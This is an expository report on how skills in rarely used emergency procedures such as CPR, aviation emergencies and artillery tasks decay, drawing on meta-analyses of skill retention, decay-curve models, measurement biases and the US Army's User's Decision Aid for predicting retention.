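# Skill Decay in Rarely Practised Emergency Procedures

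## What an emergency procedure demands of the person who performs it

Skill decay is the loss of a skill after a period of disuse. The problem is worst for emergency procedures, the sequences of actions that people learn in advance for events such as a cardiac arrest, an engine failure or a reactor fault. Someone may learn such a procedure in an afternoon and then not need it for years. Psychologists have studied the loss of unused skills since the early twentieth century, at first with typewriting and juggling. Much of the later research came from armed forces and hospitals, which have to rely on people who last practised long ago.

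Suppose an office worker took a course in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and rescue breaths that keep blood moving in someone whose heart has stopped. She passed the test twelve months ago and received a card, which is valid for two years under the American Heart Association's *Course Card Information*. She has not practised on a manikin since. This morning a colleague slides off his chair in the next room, and no one else on that floor of the building has had any training.

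### The parts of a response

She first has to notice that something is wrong, through a wall and while doing other work. Then she has to recognise what has happened and work out which procedure applies. The man may have fainted, had a seizure or gone into cardiac arrest, and a person in cardiac arrest sometimes gasps in a way that looks like breathing. Once she decides it is cardiac arrest, she has to recall the steps of CPR in the right order and carry them out with enough force and at the right pace. Throughout, she has to coordinate with other people, because someone must phone for an ambulance, someone must fetch the defibrillator, and someone should take over when her arms tire.

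US nuclear regulators use a similar division to analyse human error. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016) reviewed the psychology of control-room work and sorted it into detecting, understanding, decisionmaking, action and teamwork. The commission kept five nearly identical functions in a later method for calculating the probability of human error. These functions closely match the office worker's tasks, except in how they classify recall and the choice of procedure. Written procedures prescribe most of what reactor operators do, so the commission's scheme covers forgotten steps under action instead of giving recall its own heading. The office worker has no written procedure in front of her, so recall is a separate task for her. The commission counts choosing between procedures as decisionmaking, while this report includes it in the recognition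 step.

Each part calls on a different kind of skill. Noticing depends on perception and attention, which is limited. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission researchers point out that a person can miss a faint signal or be overloaded by too many meaningful ones at once. Recognition is closer to diagnosis. The person has to fit scattered facts into a mental picture of the situation, and can go wrong if the facts or the picture are wrong, or if she fails to fit a new fact into the picture. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, written for NASA by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005), gives the example of Swissair flight 111. Its crew could not tell at first whether they were dealing with a fire or with ordinary output from the air conditioning, and skill at the controls does not help with that question.

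Recall is memory for a sequence, including remembering to do something later at the right moment. A checklist can replace much of this recall if there is time to read it. In April 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore away from a Boeing 737 that was levelling off at 24,000 feet. The crew estimated that they completed all or significant parts of 17 checklists in the 13 minutes it took them to descend and land. They worked largely from memory, and one of them told Burian and colleagues that she had time to consult the emergency checklists only twice.

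Carrying out the steps is partly a motor skill, which can range from pressing a button once to making continuous adjustments over many minutes. Coordination requires clear communication and a leader. It is also hard to rehearse, because a simulator instructor cannot convincingly play air traffic control, the cabin crew and the maintenance staff while also running the simulator and watching the pilots.

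In practice the parts overlap, and people move back and forth between them. Distinguishing them is still useful, because a failure in one part often shows up in another. When a pilot performs the wrong checklist flawlessly, an observer sees a wrong action, but the failure was in recognition, so more practice of the actions would not have helped.

### Skill decay and the failures that resemble it

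In research on training, acquisition is the initial learning of a skill, and also the level the learner has reached when training ends. The retention interval is the time between the last practice and the moment when someone tests or needs the skill, which is twelve months for the office worker. A refresher is a later practice session meant to restore or keep up the skill, and it starts a new retention interval.

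In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 53 articles and found that people lost more skill after longer intervals without practice. They add that the interval may act through mechanisms other than time itself. Mental rehearsal also counts as practice, so they excluded studies in which people rehearsed during the interval. The date of someone's last course is therefore only a rough guide to when they last practised.

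Suppose she does the compressions on her colleague badly. Her skill may have decayed over the twelve months, but other failures would look the same to a bystander.

The person performing the procedure may never have acquired the skill. Passing a test at the end of a course is weaker evidence of acquisition than it seems. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed experiments on motor and verbal learning and concluded that performance during training is often an unreliable index of lasting learning. Practising one thing repeatedly in a single session usually improves performance that day, but spreading the practice out usually does more for long-term retention, and a one-afternoon course leaves little room for that.

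A person may also have learned the skill in a form that does not carry over to a real emergency. In *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, Schmidt and Bjork (1992) name two aims of training: long-term performance and the ability to transfer what was learned to related tasks and altered contexts. A course can achieve one without the other. Someone who has only practised chest compressions on a manikin on a clean floor, with an instructor counting aloud, may not know how to perform them in a narrow gap between two desks.

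Airline training has the same weakness. Crews in simulators typically face one malfunction after another, often without seeing any of them through to the end, and the checklist nearly always works. Burian and colleagues examined 107 reports of real emergencies and abnormal situations. Of these, 22 were "textbook" cases, with a single, much-practised malfunction and a good checklist. Crews handled 19 of the textbook cases well, but only 6 of the other 85. Poor transfer from training cannot explain the whole gap, because the other cases are harder, crews practise the textbook ones more, and pilots choose what to report. Even so, the figures suggest that a crew's good performance in standard simulator exercises is little indication of how well it would handle other emergencies.

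Finally, stress may prevent people from using a skill they still have. Under threat and heavy workload, attention narrows to whatever seems most salient or threatening, and working memory, the capacity to hold and use information in mind, shrinks. Well-learned motor skills hold up much better. The effect of stress should therefore be recognisable in an experienced person who performs the physical steps well but gets the diagnosis wrong. The office worker's physical skills are probably not protected in this way, since one afternoon is too short to make compressions well learned.

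One can largely distinguish these explanations by measuring performance at the end of training, performance at the first retest, and the speed of relearning. The retest should repeat the original task in calm conditions.

| Explanation | End of training | First retest, same task, calm | Relearning | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acquired | Poor | Poor | About as slow as the first time | None needed |
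| Skill decay | Good | Poor | Faster than the first time | None needed |
| Does not transfer | Good | Good | Little to relearn | Performance drops when the details or setting change |
| Blocked by stress | Good | Good | Little to relearn | Performance drops when the same task comes with pressure |

Poor transfer and stress give the same results on all three measurements, so the examiner needs more retests to tell them apart. The examiner can change the details of the task in calm conditions, then use the familiar task under time pressure in a separate retest.

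The speed of relearning is important in this scheme. Early learning theorists treated rapid relearning as a sign that something had stayed in memory even though the person could not produce it on demand. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a later theory that likewise separates how firmly memory stores a skill from how easily a person can retrieve it at a given moment. A good score at the end of training, followed by a poor retest and slow relearning, fits no row of the table. One would expect roughly this pattern from someone who crammed. She lost some of the skill but had never learned it firmly, so better initial training would probably help her more than frequent refreshers.

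The examiner also has to record the first attempt at the retest separately. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, found that medical students stitched more slowly a year after their course but regained their old speed on a second attempt minutes later, although the quality of their work did not fully recover. The students had been able to warm up before the earlier tests but not before the one-year test, so part of the drop may not be decay. The first attempt is still the relevant one for emergencies, because clinicians cannot warm up before treating a cardiac arrest either.

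After a real emergency, investigators can seldom run this test. They may have a training record for the first measurement, but they have one performance under pressure instead of a calm retest, and usually no data on relearning. The explanations can also combine. The crew of Air France flight 447, lost over the Atlantic in 2009, had hardly practised the degraded mode they faced, so it is hard to say how much skill they had to lose.

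### Why work does not supply the practice

Most people keep their occupational skills because they use them at work. A rare event does not happen often enough to provide that practice. Suppose that a worker meets a certain event once in 20 years on average, and that the chance is the same every day regardless of when the last one happened. The chance of meeting it on a given day is about 1 in 7,300, so the chance of going ten years, or 3,650 days, without it is (1 − 1/7,300)^3,650, or about e^(−0.5), which is about 61%. In general, if an event happens once in T years on average, the chance of not meeting it in t years is e^(−t/T).

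By the same formula, a worker has a 90% chance of never performing the procedure outside training during the two years for which a CPR card is valid. Over a 30-year career the chance is 22%, so more than one worker in five would retire without ever performing it outside training. Workers who do face the emergency get little practice from it. Over ten years, about 30% face it exactly once and only 9% face it more often.

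In real workforces, the share of workers who go ten years without facing the event is likely to be higher, because the risk is uneven. If half the workers never face it and the other half face it on average once in ten years, the overall average is still once in 20 years, but the share who go ten years without it rises to 68%. Managers may not notice this lack of experience. Among twenty workers who each face the event on average once in 20 years, there will be about one case a year, so the event may seem familiar to managers even though most of the workers have never dealt with it. For each worker to have a 90% chance of facing the event at least once a year through work alone, it would have to occur about 2.3 times a year per person, some 46 times as often as in the example.

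General experience does not replace practice of the specific procedure. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, cites studies in which working health practitioners lost particular skills that they had not used. The practice has to come from training, but Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2003) report in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* that emergency procedures in aviation are practised twice a year or less. They add that most airlines treat the number of training days per year as fixed, so crews tend not to practise what regulation does not require.

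Training can stand in for experience, at least when the emergency follows the textbook. One pilot in a collection of reports had just had a first engine shutdown in 20 years of flying. The pilot said it felt like something done a thousand times before, and credited the simulator.

### What a valid certificate shows

The American Heart Association's *Validity of AHA eCards* (2017) describes a card as proof that the holder successfully completed a course. An electronic credential for another of the association's programmes states that the holder "has demonstrated competence" and gives the date of the last activity. Both wordings accurately describe past performance. A certificate records that a person met a standard on a certain day and gives a date until which others may rely on that record. People who passed last week and 23 months ago both hold valid cards, although the retention interval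 is about a hundred times as long for the second group.

A certificate provides the first of the three measurements but not the other two. It also covers some parts of the response better than others. Candidates taking a CPR test know that a cardiac arrest is coming, so the test does little to assess their ability to notice and recognise one.

A certificate is still useful because it reduces the chance that the holder never learned the skill, and its expiry prompts a refresher. But nobody has a reliable formula for estimating present ability from its date. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) reports that definitive answers about how much skill survives a period of disuse are elusive, despite numerous studies. To find out whether the office worker can perform CPR today, an employer would have to test her on a manikin without notice and watch her first attempt.

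## How fast unused skills are lost

To learn how fast a skill usually fades, researchers train a group of people, test them when training ends, and test them again after days or months in which they are not supposed to use the skill. Arthur and colleagues note that the typical study has no control group and often no scores from before training, so the trainees' results at the end of the course serve as the baseline.

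### From two test scores to an effect size

One study may count the errors that soldiers make in assembling a machine gun, while another times students tying a surgical knot. To compare them, researchers convert each change into an effect size, called d:

d = (mean score at the retest − mean score at the end of training) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation (SD) combines the spread of participants' scores on the two occasions into one figure. Suppose a class averages 80 points at the end of training and 72 points six months later, with an SD of 10 both times. Then d = (72 − 80)/10 = −0.8. A negative value means a loss. Where a lower score is better, as with errors or time taken, researchers reverse the sign. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

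If scores are normally distributed, an average trainee whose score falls by one SD would outscore only 16% of the class's scores at the end of training. A trainee who had outscored 90% of the class would outscore about 61% after the same loss.

An effect size (d) measures a drop in scores relative to how much the trainees differ from one another, not as a percentage of the skill, so the same eight-point drop gives a larger d in a uniform class than in a mixed one. Arthur and colleagues mistakenly treat it as a percentage when they write that after more than a year the average participant was performing at less than 92% of the earlier level. Their figure of −1.4 means that the average participant scored lower than about 92% of the group had scored at the end of training.

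### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes from many studies and usually gives larger studies more weight. For theirs, Arthur and colleagues extracted 189 data points from 53 articles. In their summary, the loss ranges from d = −0.01 immediately after training to −1.4 after more than a year without use, but their detailed results are much less orderly than this range suggests. They dropped 11 extreme values and sorted the remaining 178 by retention interval.

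| Retention interval | Data points | Mean effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The first and last values differ slightly from those in the summary. More importantly, people who waited a week or less seem to have lost more skill than people who waited one to three months. People are unlikely to recover a skill by leaving it unused for longer, so this pattern probably reflects differences between the studies. Each row comes from different studies, with different tasks and people, and half of all the data points are in the row for one to seven days.

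Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis with studies from the same period but included only skills that involve physical movement. For accuracy, the loss within a week shrank to −0.13. It was −1.12 between six months and a year and −2.51 beyond a year, but those two averages come from only six and seven data points. Tatel suggests that the choice of tasks explains much of the difference, because Arthur and colleagues had included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. The large early loss they found may therefore be weak evidence of how quickly people lose physical skills.

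Wang's 2010 dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered only research relevant to training in organisations, with 111 effects from 35 manuscripts. The average loss was −0.38. It was −0.08 for intervals of less than a day and between −0.24 and −0.84 for longer ones, with no clear linear relation between interval length and loss. Wang's regression nevertheless linked longer intervals to greater decay. The two results are compatible, because the average loss can rise and fall from one interval to the next while still tending to grow overall. But Wang had no data beyond 180 days, as Tatel points out, so the analysis cannot show how much skill people lose after a year without practice.

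In *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the largest analysis so far, Tatel and Ackerman pooled 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. They treated time as a continuous variable rather than sorting the intervals into groups. The loss grew by 0.08 SD a month on measures of accuracy, and by 0.06 SD a month on measures of speed and on mixed measures combining the two. People had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

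Tatel's dissertation, an earlier version of this work, describes how such figures are produced. It has the same 457 reports and monthly rates, but 1,352 effect sizes instead of 1,344. It focuses more on the time until the whole gain has disappeared, which Tatel estimates at between one and two and a half years. He and his assistants screened more than 20,000 abstracts for studies in which adults physically performed a task and repeated it at least 24 hours later. He then fitted a straight line to each type of measure. The table combines his lines with the half-loss times from the published paper.

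| Measure | Effect sizes | Fitted line (t in months) | Predicted d at 6 months | Predicted d at 12 months | Average gain from training | Half the gain gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 829 | d = −0.25 − 0.08t | −0.72 | −1.18 | 1.49 SD | 6.5 months |
| Speed | 267 | d = −0.14 − 0.06t | −0.52 | −0.90 | 1.89 SD | 13 months |
| Mixed | 180 | d = −0.58 − 0.06t | −0.96 | −1.33 | 2.47 SD | 11 months |

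None of the lines starts at zero. The line for accuracy already has a loss of 0.25 SD at the start, so it gives a loss of 0.72 SD at six months, rather than the 0.48 SD obtained by multiplying the monthly rate by six. The starting loss also shortens the half-loss time. Half of the accuracy gain is about 0.75 SD, and the line reaches a loss of that size after roughly six and a half months. Starting from zero, at 0.08 SD a month, it would take more than nine months.

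The half-loss times are also less precise than they look. Tatel estimated the accuracy gain from 560 effect sizes and the loss from 829, so the two estimates come partly from different studies. The SDs are not quite the same unit either, since beginners' scores may be more or less spread out than those of people who have finished a course. Tatel advises caution because the three types of measure come from different mixtures of tasks. For example, most of the mixed measures come from medicine and dentistry.

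The length of the interval accounts for little of the real variation between studies (13.8% for accuracy, 4.9% for speed and 15.4% for mixed measures). After Tatel allowed for the interval, about 83% of the remaining variation in accuracy reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The true effects scatter around the accuracy line with an SD of 0.65. If that scatter is roughly normal, about 95% of true effects at six months would lie between a loss of 2.0 SD and a gain of 0.55 SD. The average is therefore a weak guide for a trainer responsible for one procedure.

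The monthly rate for accuracy also depends on which reports one counts. Loss grew 0.09 SD a month more slowly in unpublished reports than in published ones, a gap at least as large as the pooled rate. But the unpublished reports showed somewhat more loss on average, and Tatel thinks it unlikely that publication bias substantially changed his results. His view seems reasonable for the existence of decay, which all three meta-analyses support, but less so for the exact rate of 0.08 SD a month.

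### The shape of the curve

A monthly rate is meaningful only if the loss continues at the same pace. Three simple curves describe other ways the loss might proceed. R(t) is the share of the training gain that remains after t months.

- On a straight line, R(t) = 1 − bt, and people lose the same amount every month.
- On an exponential curve, R(t) = e^(−kt), and they lose the same proportion of what is left every month.
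- On a power-law curve, R(t) = (1 + t)^(−p), and even the proportion they lose gets smaller as time passes.

We can compare the curves by assuming that each leaves half of the gain at 6.5 months, as in the accuracy estimate. Then b = 1/13, k = ln 2/6.5 ≈ 0.107 and p = ln 2/ln 7.5 ≈ 0.344.

| Time without practice | Straight line | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 90% | 79% |
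| 3 months | 77% | 73% | 62% |
| 6.5 months | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 months | 8% | 28% | 41% |
| 24 months | 0% | 8% | 33% |

The choice of curve affects how much a refresher has to reteach. On the straight line, none of the gain from training remains after 13 months, so a refresher at two years would mean teaching the skill again. On the power-law curve, people lose a fifth of the gain in the first month but still have a third of it after two years.

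Tatel's straight line for accuracy cannot hold indefinitely. The gain from training falls to zero a little after 15 months, and beyond that the line would put trained people below their level before the course. Tatel also describes early experiments in which people at first did worse than when they had stopped practising, but relearned the skill in less time than it had originally taken them, so they had kept some of it. In one of these experiments, a researcher who had learned to type tested himself after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80.

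Researchers cannot yet tell the three curves apart. Earlier reviews suggested that loss is steep at first and then slows. Arthur and colleagues intended to test this, but judged their data too far from a normal distribution for the regressions they planned, and did not want to transform the data. Tatel tried non-linear functions, which fitted speed and mixed measures no better than a line did. They fitted accuracy better, but he rejected them because they did not fall continuously, which would mean that people regain skill without practice. A decaying exponential or power-law curve never turns upward, so this result does not count against either.

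A straight line adequately summarises how procedural skills decline over the short intervals researchers have mostly studied, but Tatel's conclusion that the decline is linear is less safe for longer ones. Of the 493 retention intervals in his main dataset, 44% were shorter than a week. Only 29 were longer than six months, and 14 of those were longer than a year. He left the two longest, of five and ten years, out of the regression because they would have skewed the slope. The possible decay curves differ most at long intervals, where there are fewest data. At 12 months, the exponential and the power law differ by about 13 percentage points of the training gain, or 0.2 SD for accuracy. The scatter between studies is 0.65 SD, so a handful of results from different tasks cannot show which curve fits better.

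The initial loss of 0.25 SD could reflect a steep early drop, since a straight line fitted to such a curve would start below zero. A lack of warm-up before the retest, as with the microsurgery students, could also produce this loss without any decay.

Pooling also complicates this, because an average of several curves can have a different shape from each of them. Suppose one skill decays exponentially with a half-life of 2 months and another with a half-life of 24 months. On average, people keep 36% after a year and 25% after two. They lose 64% in the first year but only 31% of the remainder in the second, so the average rate of loss slows as it would under a power law, even though each skill decays at a constant proportional rate. To find the curve for a given procedure, researchers would have to train many people on it in the same way and test a separate group at each of several delays.

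### From standard deviations to pass rates

Managers usually want to know how many of their staff could still pass the test. Suppose that 90% of a large class pass a practical test when training ends. If the scores are normally distributed, the average trainee is then 1.28 SD above the pass mark. If accuracy falls by 0.08 SD a month and the spread stays constant, the share who would still pass after t months is

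Φ(1.28 − 0.08t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x SD from its mean. After six months the average trainee is 0.80 SD above the mark and about 79% would pass. After twelve months the margin is 0.32 SD and about 63% would pass.

This calculation uses only the monthly rate from Tatel's line and leaves out the initial loss. Including that loss lowers the calculated pass rate to about 71% at six months and 54% at twelve. Whether to include it depends on its cause. If it comes from a lack of warm-up, it belongs in a forecast for emergencies but not in a forecast for a test that allows a practice run.

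A more serious assumption is that skill in this procedure declines at the average rate. The pass rate after six months could be anywhere from about 24% to 97%, given the range of true effects above. Some of that range reflects the kind of task. In Tatel's data, accuracy fell by about 0.16 SD a month on laboratory tasks but only about 0.05 SD a month on real-world ones.

The assumption of a normal distribution may also be wrong. Some instructors train people only until they pass, which leaves many of them just above the pass mark, where a small loss of skill is enough to fail them. If a test is so easy that nearly everyone gets full marks, trainees may have a good deal of skill that it does not measure, and their scores could stay high for some time while that extra skill fades.

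The spread of scores may also change. It widens when some people rehearse or meet the task at work and others do neither. If the SD were 50% larger after a year, and the average had fallen by the same number of points, 58% would pass instead of 63%. Once the average is below the pass mark, however, a wider spread increases the pass rate, because more people score far enough above the average to pass.

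The example also assumes a constant rate of loss. If skills follow something like the power-law curve, the pass rate falls quickly in the first weeks and then levels off, so the estimate for one month would be too high and the estimate for two years too low. And it assumes the class takes the same test under the same calm conditions, so even a correct forecast of 79% would apply only to test results.

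The 79% figure describes the class as a whole, not each trainee's chance of passing. Someone who barely passed at the end of the course is much more likely to fail later than someone who passed easily, so an employer who has kept the original scores can estimate each trainee's risk better than one who has kept only the certificates.

### Why the measurements are biased

All of these estimates depend on how researchers measured performance in the original studies. For *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature*, Ackerman and Tatel trained 150 people on four tasks and tested them again after a month. Two tasks simulated air traffic control, one more realistically than the other, and two were versions of a search task that relied on perception and memory. Different ways of measuring and analysing performance biased interpretations of the decay, especially where people relearned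 the task during the retest.

People relearn a skill while they are being tested on it, which makes the loss look too small. Suppose a trainee makes one error per attempt at the end of a course. A year later she makes six errors on her first attempt and one on each of the next nine. Her first attempt is five errors worse than before, but her average over all ten is only half an error worse. Tatel used the first attempt whenever he could, but many researchers had published only an average. In continuous tasks such as steering or tracking a target, people may also relearn within a single attempt, so even the first score may be too good.

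In 378 of Tatel's 1,352 effect sizes, people did better at the retest than at the end of training. Most of these came from intervals of a week or less, when the retest may have been another training session, but 122 came from longer ones. Small studies will produce some apparent gains by chance. Tatel thinks measurement faults are also responsible, and that the true losses may be larger than his estimates.

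Practice during the interval also makes the measured loss too small. Medical students may use a simulator or encounter the procedure on a ward without anyone recording it. Researchers can add practice themselves by testing the same trainees at one month and again at six, because the first test helps them remember the procedure. Tatel recommends separate groups for the two delays.

Many participants also fail to return for retests. In one study in Tatel's dataset, 13,176 people completed the training, 726 came to the first retest and 258 to the second. The study will underestimate the loss if those who return are keener or more confident than the rest, but overestimate it if they return because they feel they need help.

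If a day of repetition temporarily raises the score at the end of training, measuring from that score overestimates how much skill is lost.

Trading speed for accuracy can bias an estimate of skill loss in either direction. If someone has become unsure of a procedure and works slowly to avoid mistakes, researchers who count her errors will find little loss, while those who time her may find more than has occurred. Rushing would reverse both biases. Of the 122 apparent improvements after more than a week, 16 came with a decline on the other measure. Among studies that reported both measures, the correlation between the change in speed and the change in accuracy was only 0.16, so researchers learn very little about one by recording the other. Combining them into a single score does not solve the problem, because a trainee who has become slower but more careful can get the same total as one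 who has not changed. It is better to give trainees the same instructions about speed and accuracy on both occasions and to report the two results separately.

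## Which parts of a procedure are lost first

In June 1983, researchers working for the US Army trained 145 artillery soldiers on 22 tasks, such as stripping a machine gun and setting a fuze, until each soldier performed every task without a mistake. Two months later they retested 60 of the soldiers. All 60 could still select the right powder charge, but only about one in five could align the howitzer's telescope with its barrel. The average pass rate of 75% therefore doesn't reflect how well soldiers retained either task.

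*Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues, 1985) describes this experiment, the last of three that the team ran in consecutive years. The first involved vehicle mechanics and six tasks, and the second 165 infantrymen and 18 tasks. To pass, a soldier had to get every step right and, on some tasks, finish within a time limit. The team started from earlier Army studies, which had linked forgetting to a task's difficulty, its number of steps, whether one step cues the next, and whether a step seems relevant. The team also cites a 1983 review of research on military tasks by two of its members, Hagman and Rose, as evidence that soldiers forget some tasks faster than others.

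The artillery soldiers kept doing their jobs between tests. About half reported some training on the tasks in the first interval, and about 70% did in the second. Their results are therefore better evidence of which tasks and steps people forget most easily than of how fast people forget them.

### Features that make a task easy to forget

A long procedure gives people more to forget and more chances to fail a test that requires every step to be right. Setting up the collimator, an optical aiming device, takes 16 steps. At the second retest, five months after training, soldiers got 95.3% of these steps right on average, but only 49% got all 16 right. If each step independently had a 95.3% chance of success, about 46% of soldiers (0.953^16) would complete the whole task. Much of the disadvantage of long procedures can therefore come from all-or-nothing scoring, even when no single step is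 hard to remember.

Soldiers tended to miss steps that neither the equipment nor the previous step prompted. When they reassembled the M60 machine gun, their most common mistake was in replacing the cover. The hinge pin goes on the right and the latch on the left, but nothing on the gun shows this. To align the telescope, they had to subtract 2.3 mils (a mil is a small unit of angle) because of a quirk in that model of howitzer, and they consistently forgot to do this or got the subtraction wrong. They also often left out steps such as repeating a command aloud. Rose and colleagues suspect that the soldiers thought these steps unnecessary in a test, in which case they hadn't really forgotten them.

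People who understand a procedure can sometimes work out a step they have forgotten. In one artillery task, soldiers check an instrument that has two scales. They should set one scale to zero and the other to one mil, level the instrument, swap the settings and see whether it is still level. Many soldiers instead set both scales to zero, levelled the instrument and then set both to one mil, so they concluded that a working instrument was faulty. They had learned the procedure by rote and did not know enough about the instrument to see that their version could not work.

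In the infantry experiment, performance fell most on mental tasks. After two months no soldier could name the vehicles he had studied, and very few could tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones. Soldiers still did some physical tasks quite well. Between two and four months, performance stayed about the same on most physical tasks but got worse on most mental ones. Arthur and colleagues also found less loss on physical tasks in their pooled data. They note that mental skills might last better if people rehearsed them in their heads.

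The artillery results suggest that arbitrary facts account for much of the loss. To select ammunition, soldiers had to match each command to a particular shell and fuze, and nothing about a fuze indicates its use. Only 9% of soldiers did this correctly at five months, although every soldier could still choose the powder charge, which is also a mental task but has only two steps.

A good memory aid can remove most of this burden. The mechanics in the first experiment, who worked from technical manuals, made less than one error per task on average after two months, although they took longer than before. But people don't always use the aids they have. On the howitzer, some soldiers forgot to look at a conversion chart attached to the gun. When the team first tested the artillery soldiers on taking the breech apart, only 21% opened the manual. The researchers noticed that it was almost impossible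 to keep the manual open and readable while using both hands on the bulky mechanism.

Slowness matters most when there is a time limit. The instrument check had a one-minute limit. Soldiers averaged 40 seconds at the end of training and 83 seconds two months later, so even someone who remembered every step could fail. A mechanic who slowed down by the same proportion would still have passed, because the mechanics' tests had no time limit.

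Psychologists also distinguish continuous tasks, such as steering or tracking a target, from fixed sequences of separate steps, such as a preflight check. Arthur and colleagues cite early experiments, one of them on instrument flying, in which people retained continuous skills better than fixed sequences, even over months or years. The paper gives three possible reasons. Each attempt at a continuous task may involve many repetitions, so people practise it more than the number of attempts suggests. People may also remember a continuous task as a more coherent whole. Or the difference may come from how retention is measured, because tests of fixed sequences may detect smaller lapses.

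### The User's Decision Aid

The Army wanted a way to decide which tasks to retrain without testing every soldier on every task. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) describes the User's Decision Aid, a set of ten questions that trainers answer about a task, on paper or on an Apple II computer. Each answer earns points, and a higher total means soldiers should remember the task for longer.

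| Question | Points for each answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the soldier use a job or memory aid? | Yes 1; no 0 |
| 2. How good is the aid? | Excellent 56; very good 25; marginally good 2; poor 1 |
| 3. How many steps are there? | One 25; two to five 14; six to ten 12; more than ten 0 |
| 4. Must the steps follow a set order? | None 10; all 5; only some 0 |
| 5. Can the soldier tell from the task itself whether the steps are right? | All steps 22; most 19; a few 11; none 0 |
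| 6. Is there a time limit? | None 40; easy to meet 35; difficult to meet 0 |
| 7. How much thinking does it take? | Almost none 37; simple 28; complex 3; very complex 0 |
| 8. How many facts must the soldier memorise? | None 20; one to three 18; four to eight 13; more than eight 0 |
| 9. How hard are the facts to remember? | No facts 34; not hard 31; somewhat hard 12; very hard 0 |
| 10. How much motor skill does it take? | None 2; small amount 0; considerable 16; very great 3 |

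Raters skip question 2 if there is no aid, questions 3 to 5 if the aid is excellent, and questions 4 and 5 if the task has only one step. They then add up the points.

The team first derived the points from 54 infantry and basic-training tasks. For each answer, they averaged the two-month pass rates of the tasks given that answer, then weighted the questions by how well they predicted the results. They later repeated the process with the artillery tasks included. Some of the points have little evidence behind them. None of the original 54 tasks had an excellent aid, so the researchers gave that answer the combined weight of the questions it lets the rater skip. A task with an excellent aid therefore gets 57 points from the first two questions, which is the sum of the top marks for questions 3 to 5. No task can earn more than 46 points from those three questions, because the top mark for question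 3 goes only to one-step tasks, which skip questions 4 and 5.

If S is the total score, the percentage of soldiers who can still perform the task after t weeks is

100 × ((S − 80)/100)^(t/8)

Subtracting 80 from the score gives the predicted percentage after eight weeks. Every further eight weeks multiplies that percentage by the same fraction, so the decline is exponential. In the manual's example, a score of 140 gives 60% after eight weeks and 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, after sixteen. The formula only makes sense for scores between 80 and 180. A task that scored 80 would be lost immediately, and one that scored 180 would never be forgotten.

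### Scoring CPR

For example, suppose the examiner in the office worker's CPR test expects eight steps in order: check for a response, call for help, check breathing, place the hands, give 30 compressions, open the airway, give two breaths, and return to compressions. In the manual, Rose and colleagues ask raters to score a task as soldiers perform it in a test, not in the field.

| Question | Answer | Reason | Points |
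|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aid | No | She works from memory | 0 |
| 2. Quality of aid | Skipped | There is no aid | – |
| 3. Steps | Six to ten | There are eight | 12 |
| 4. Order | All in order | The examiner requires it | 5 |
| 5. Signs that a step is right | A few steps | The chest rises when a breath goes in, but she cannot see how deep her compressions are | 11 |
| 6. Time limit | Easy to meet | She has to keep up a certain pace | 35 |
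| 7. Thinking | Simple | She knows that the test is about cardiac arrest | 28 |
| 8. Facts | Four to eight | They include hand position, depth, pace and the ratio of compressions to breaths | 13 |
| 9. Difficulty of facts | Somewhat hard | Several are exact numbers | 12 |
| 10. Motor skill | Small amount | She mostly pushes, but has to control depth and pace | 0 |
| Total | | | 116 |

The predicted share of people who could still do everything correctly is 36% after eight weeks, 13% after sixteen and about 4% after half a year.

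Other reasonable answers would change the forecast greatly. If the examiner were so strict about pace that many candidates failed, question 6 would earn no points and the eight-week forecast would fall to 1%. Treating the numbers as easy to remember would instead raise the forecast to 55%. Raters using an earlier version of the questions agreed closely, but Rose and colleagues did not formally check agreement on the reworded ones.

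In a real emergency the office worker also has to recognise the cardiac arrest. This is arguably a decision based on subtle clues, which the manual classes as complex thinking. Question 7 would then score 3 points instead of 28, and the eight-week prediction would be 11%. The questions were not designed for this use, so the result gives only a rough idea of how much the recognition step could add to the difficulty.

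An excellent aid, such as a device that talked her through every step and supplied all the facts, would have the opposite effect. The score would be 174, which predicts that 94% of users would succeed after eight weeks and 67% after a year. However, these figures depend on the points that the researchers assigned to excellent aids without any data on them.

### How well the predictions matched the tests

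Rose and colleagues compared their predictions for the 22 artillery tasks with what the soldiers actually did.

| Time since training | Average predicted pass rate | Average actual pass rate | Correlation across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 75% | 0.91 |
| 5 months | 53% | 60% | 0.61 |
| 7 months | 41% | 79% | 0.71 |

A correlation of 0.91 means that the method ranked the tasks very well at two months. Its predictions of the pass rates themselves were less accurate, with a typical error on a single task of about 9 percentage points at two months and 19 at five. The paper reports a much smaller error, less than half a percentage point per task, for the predictions used to choose the formula. But that figure is the difference between the average prediction and the average result, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

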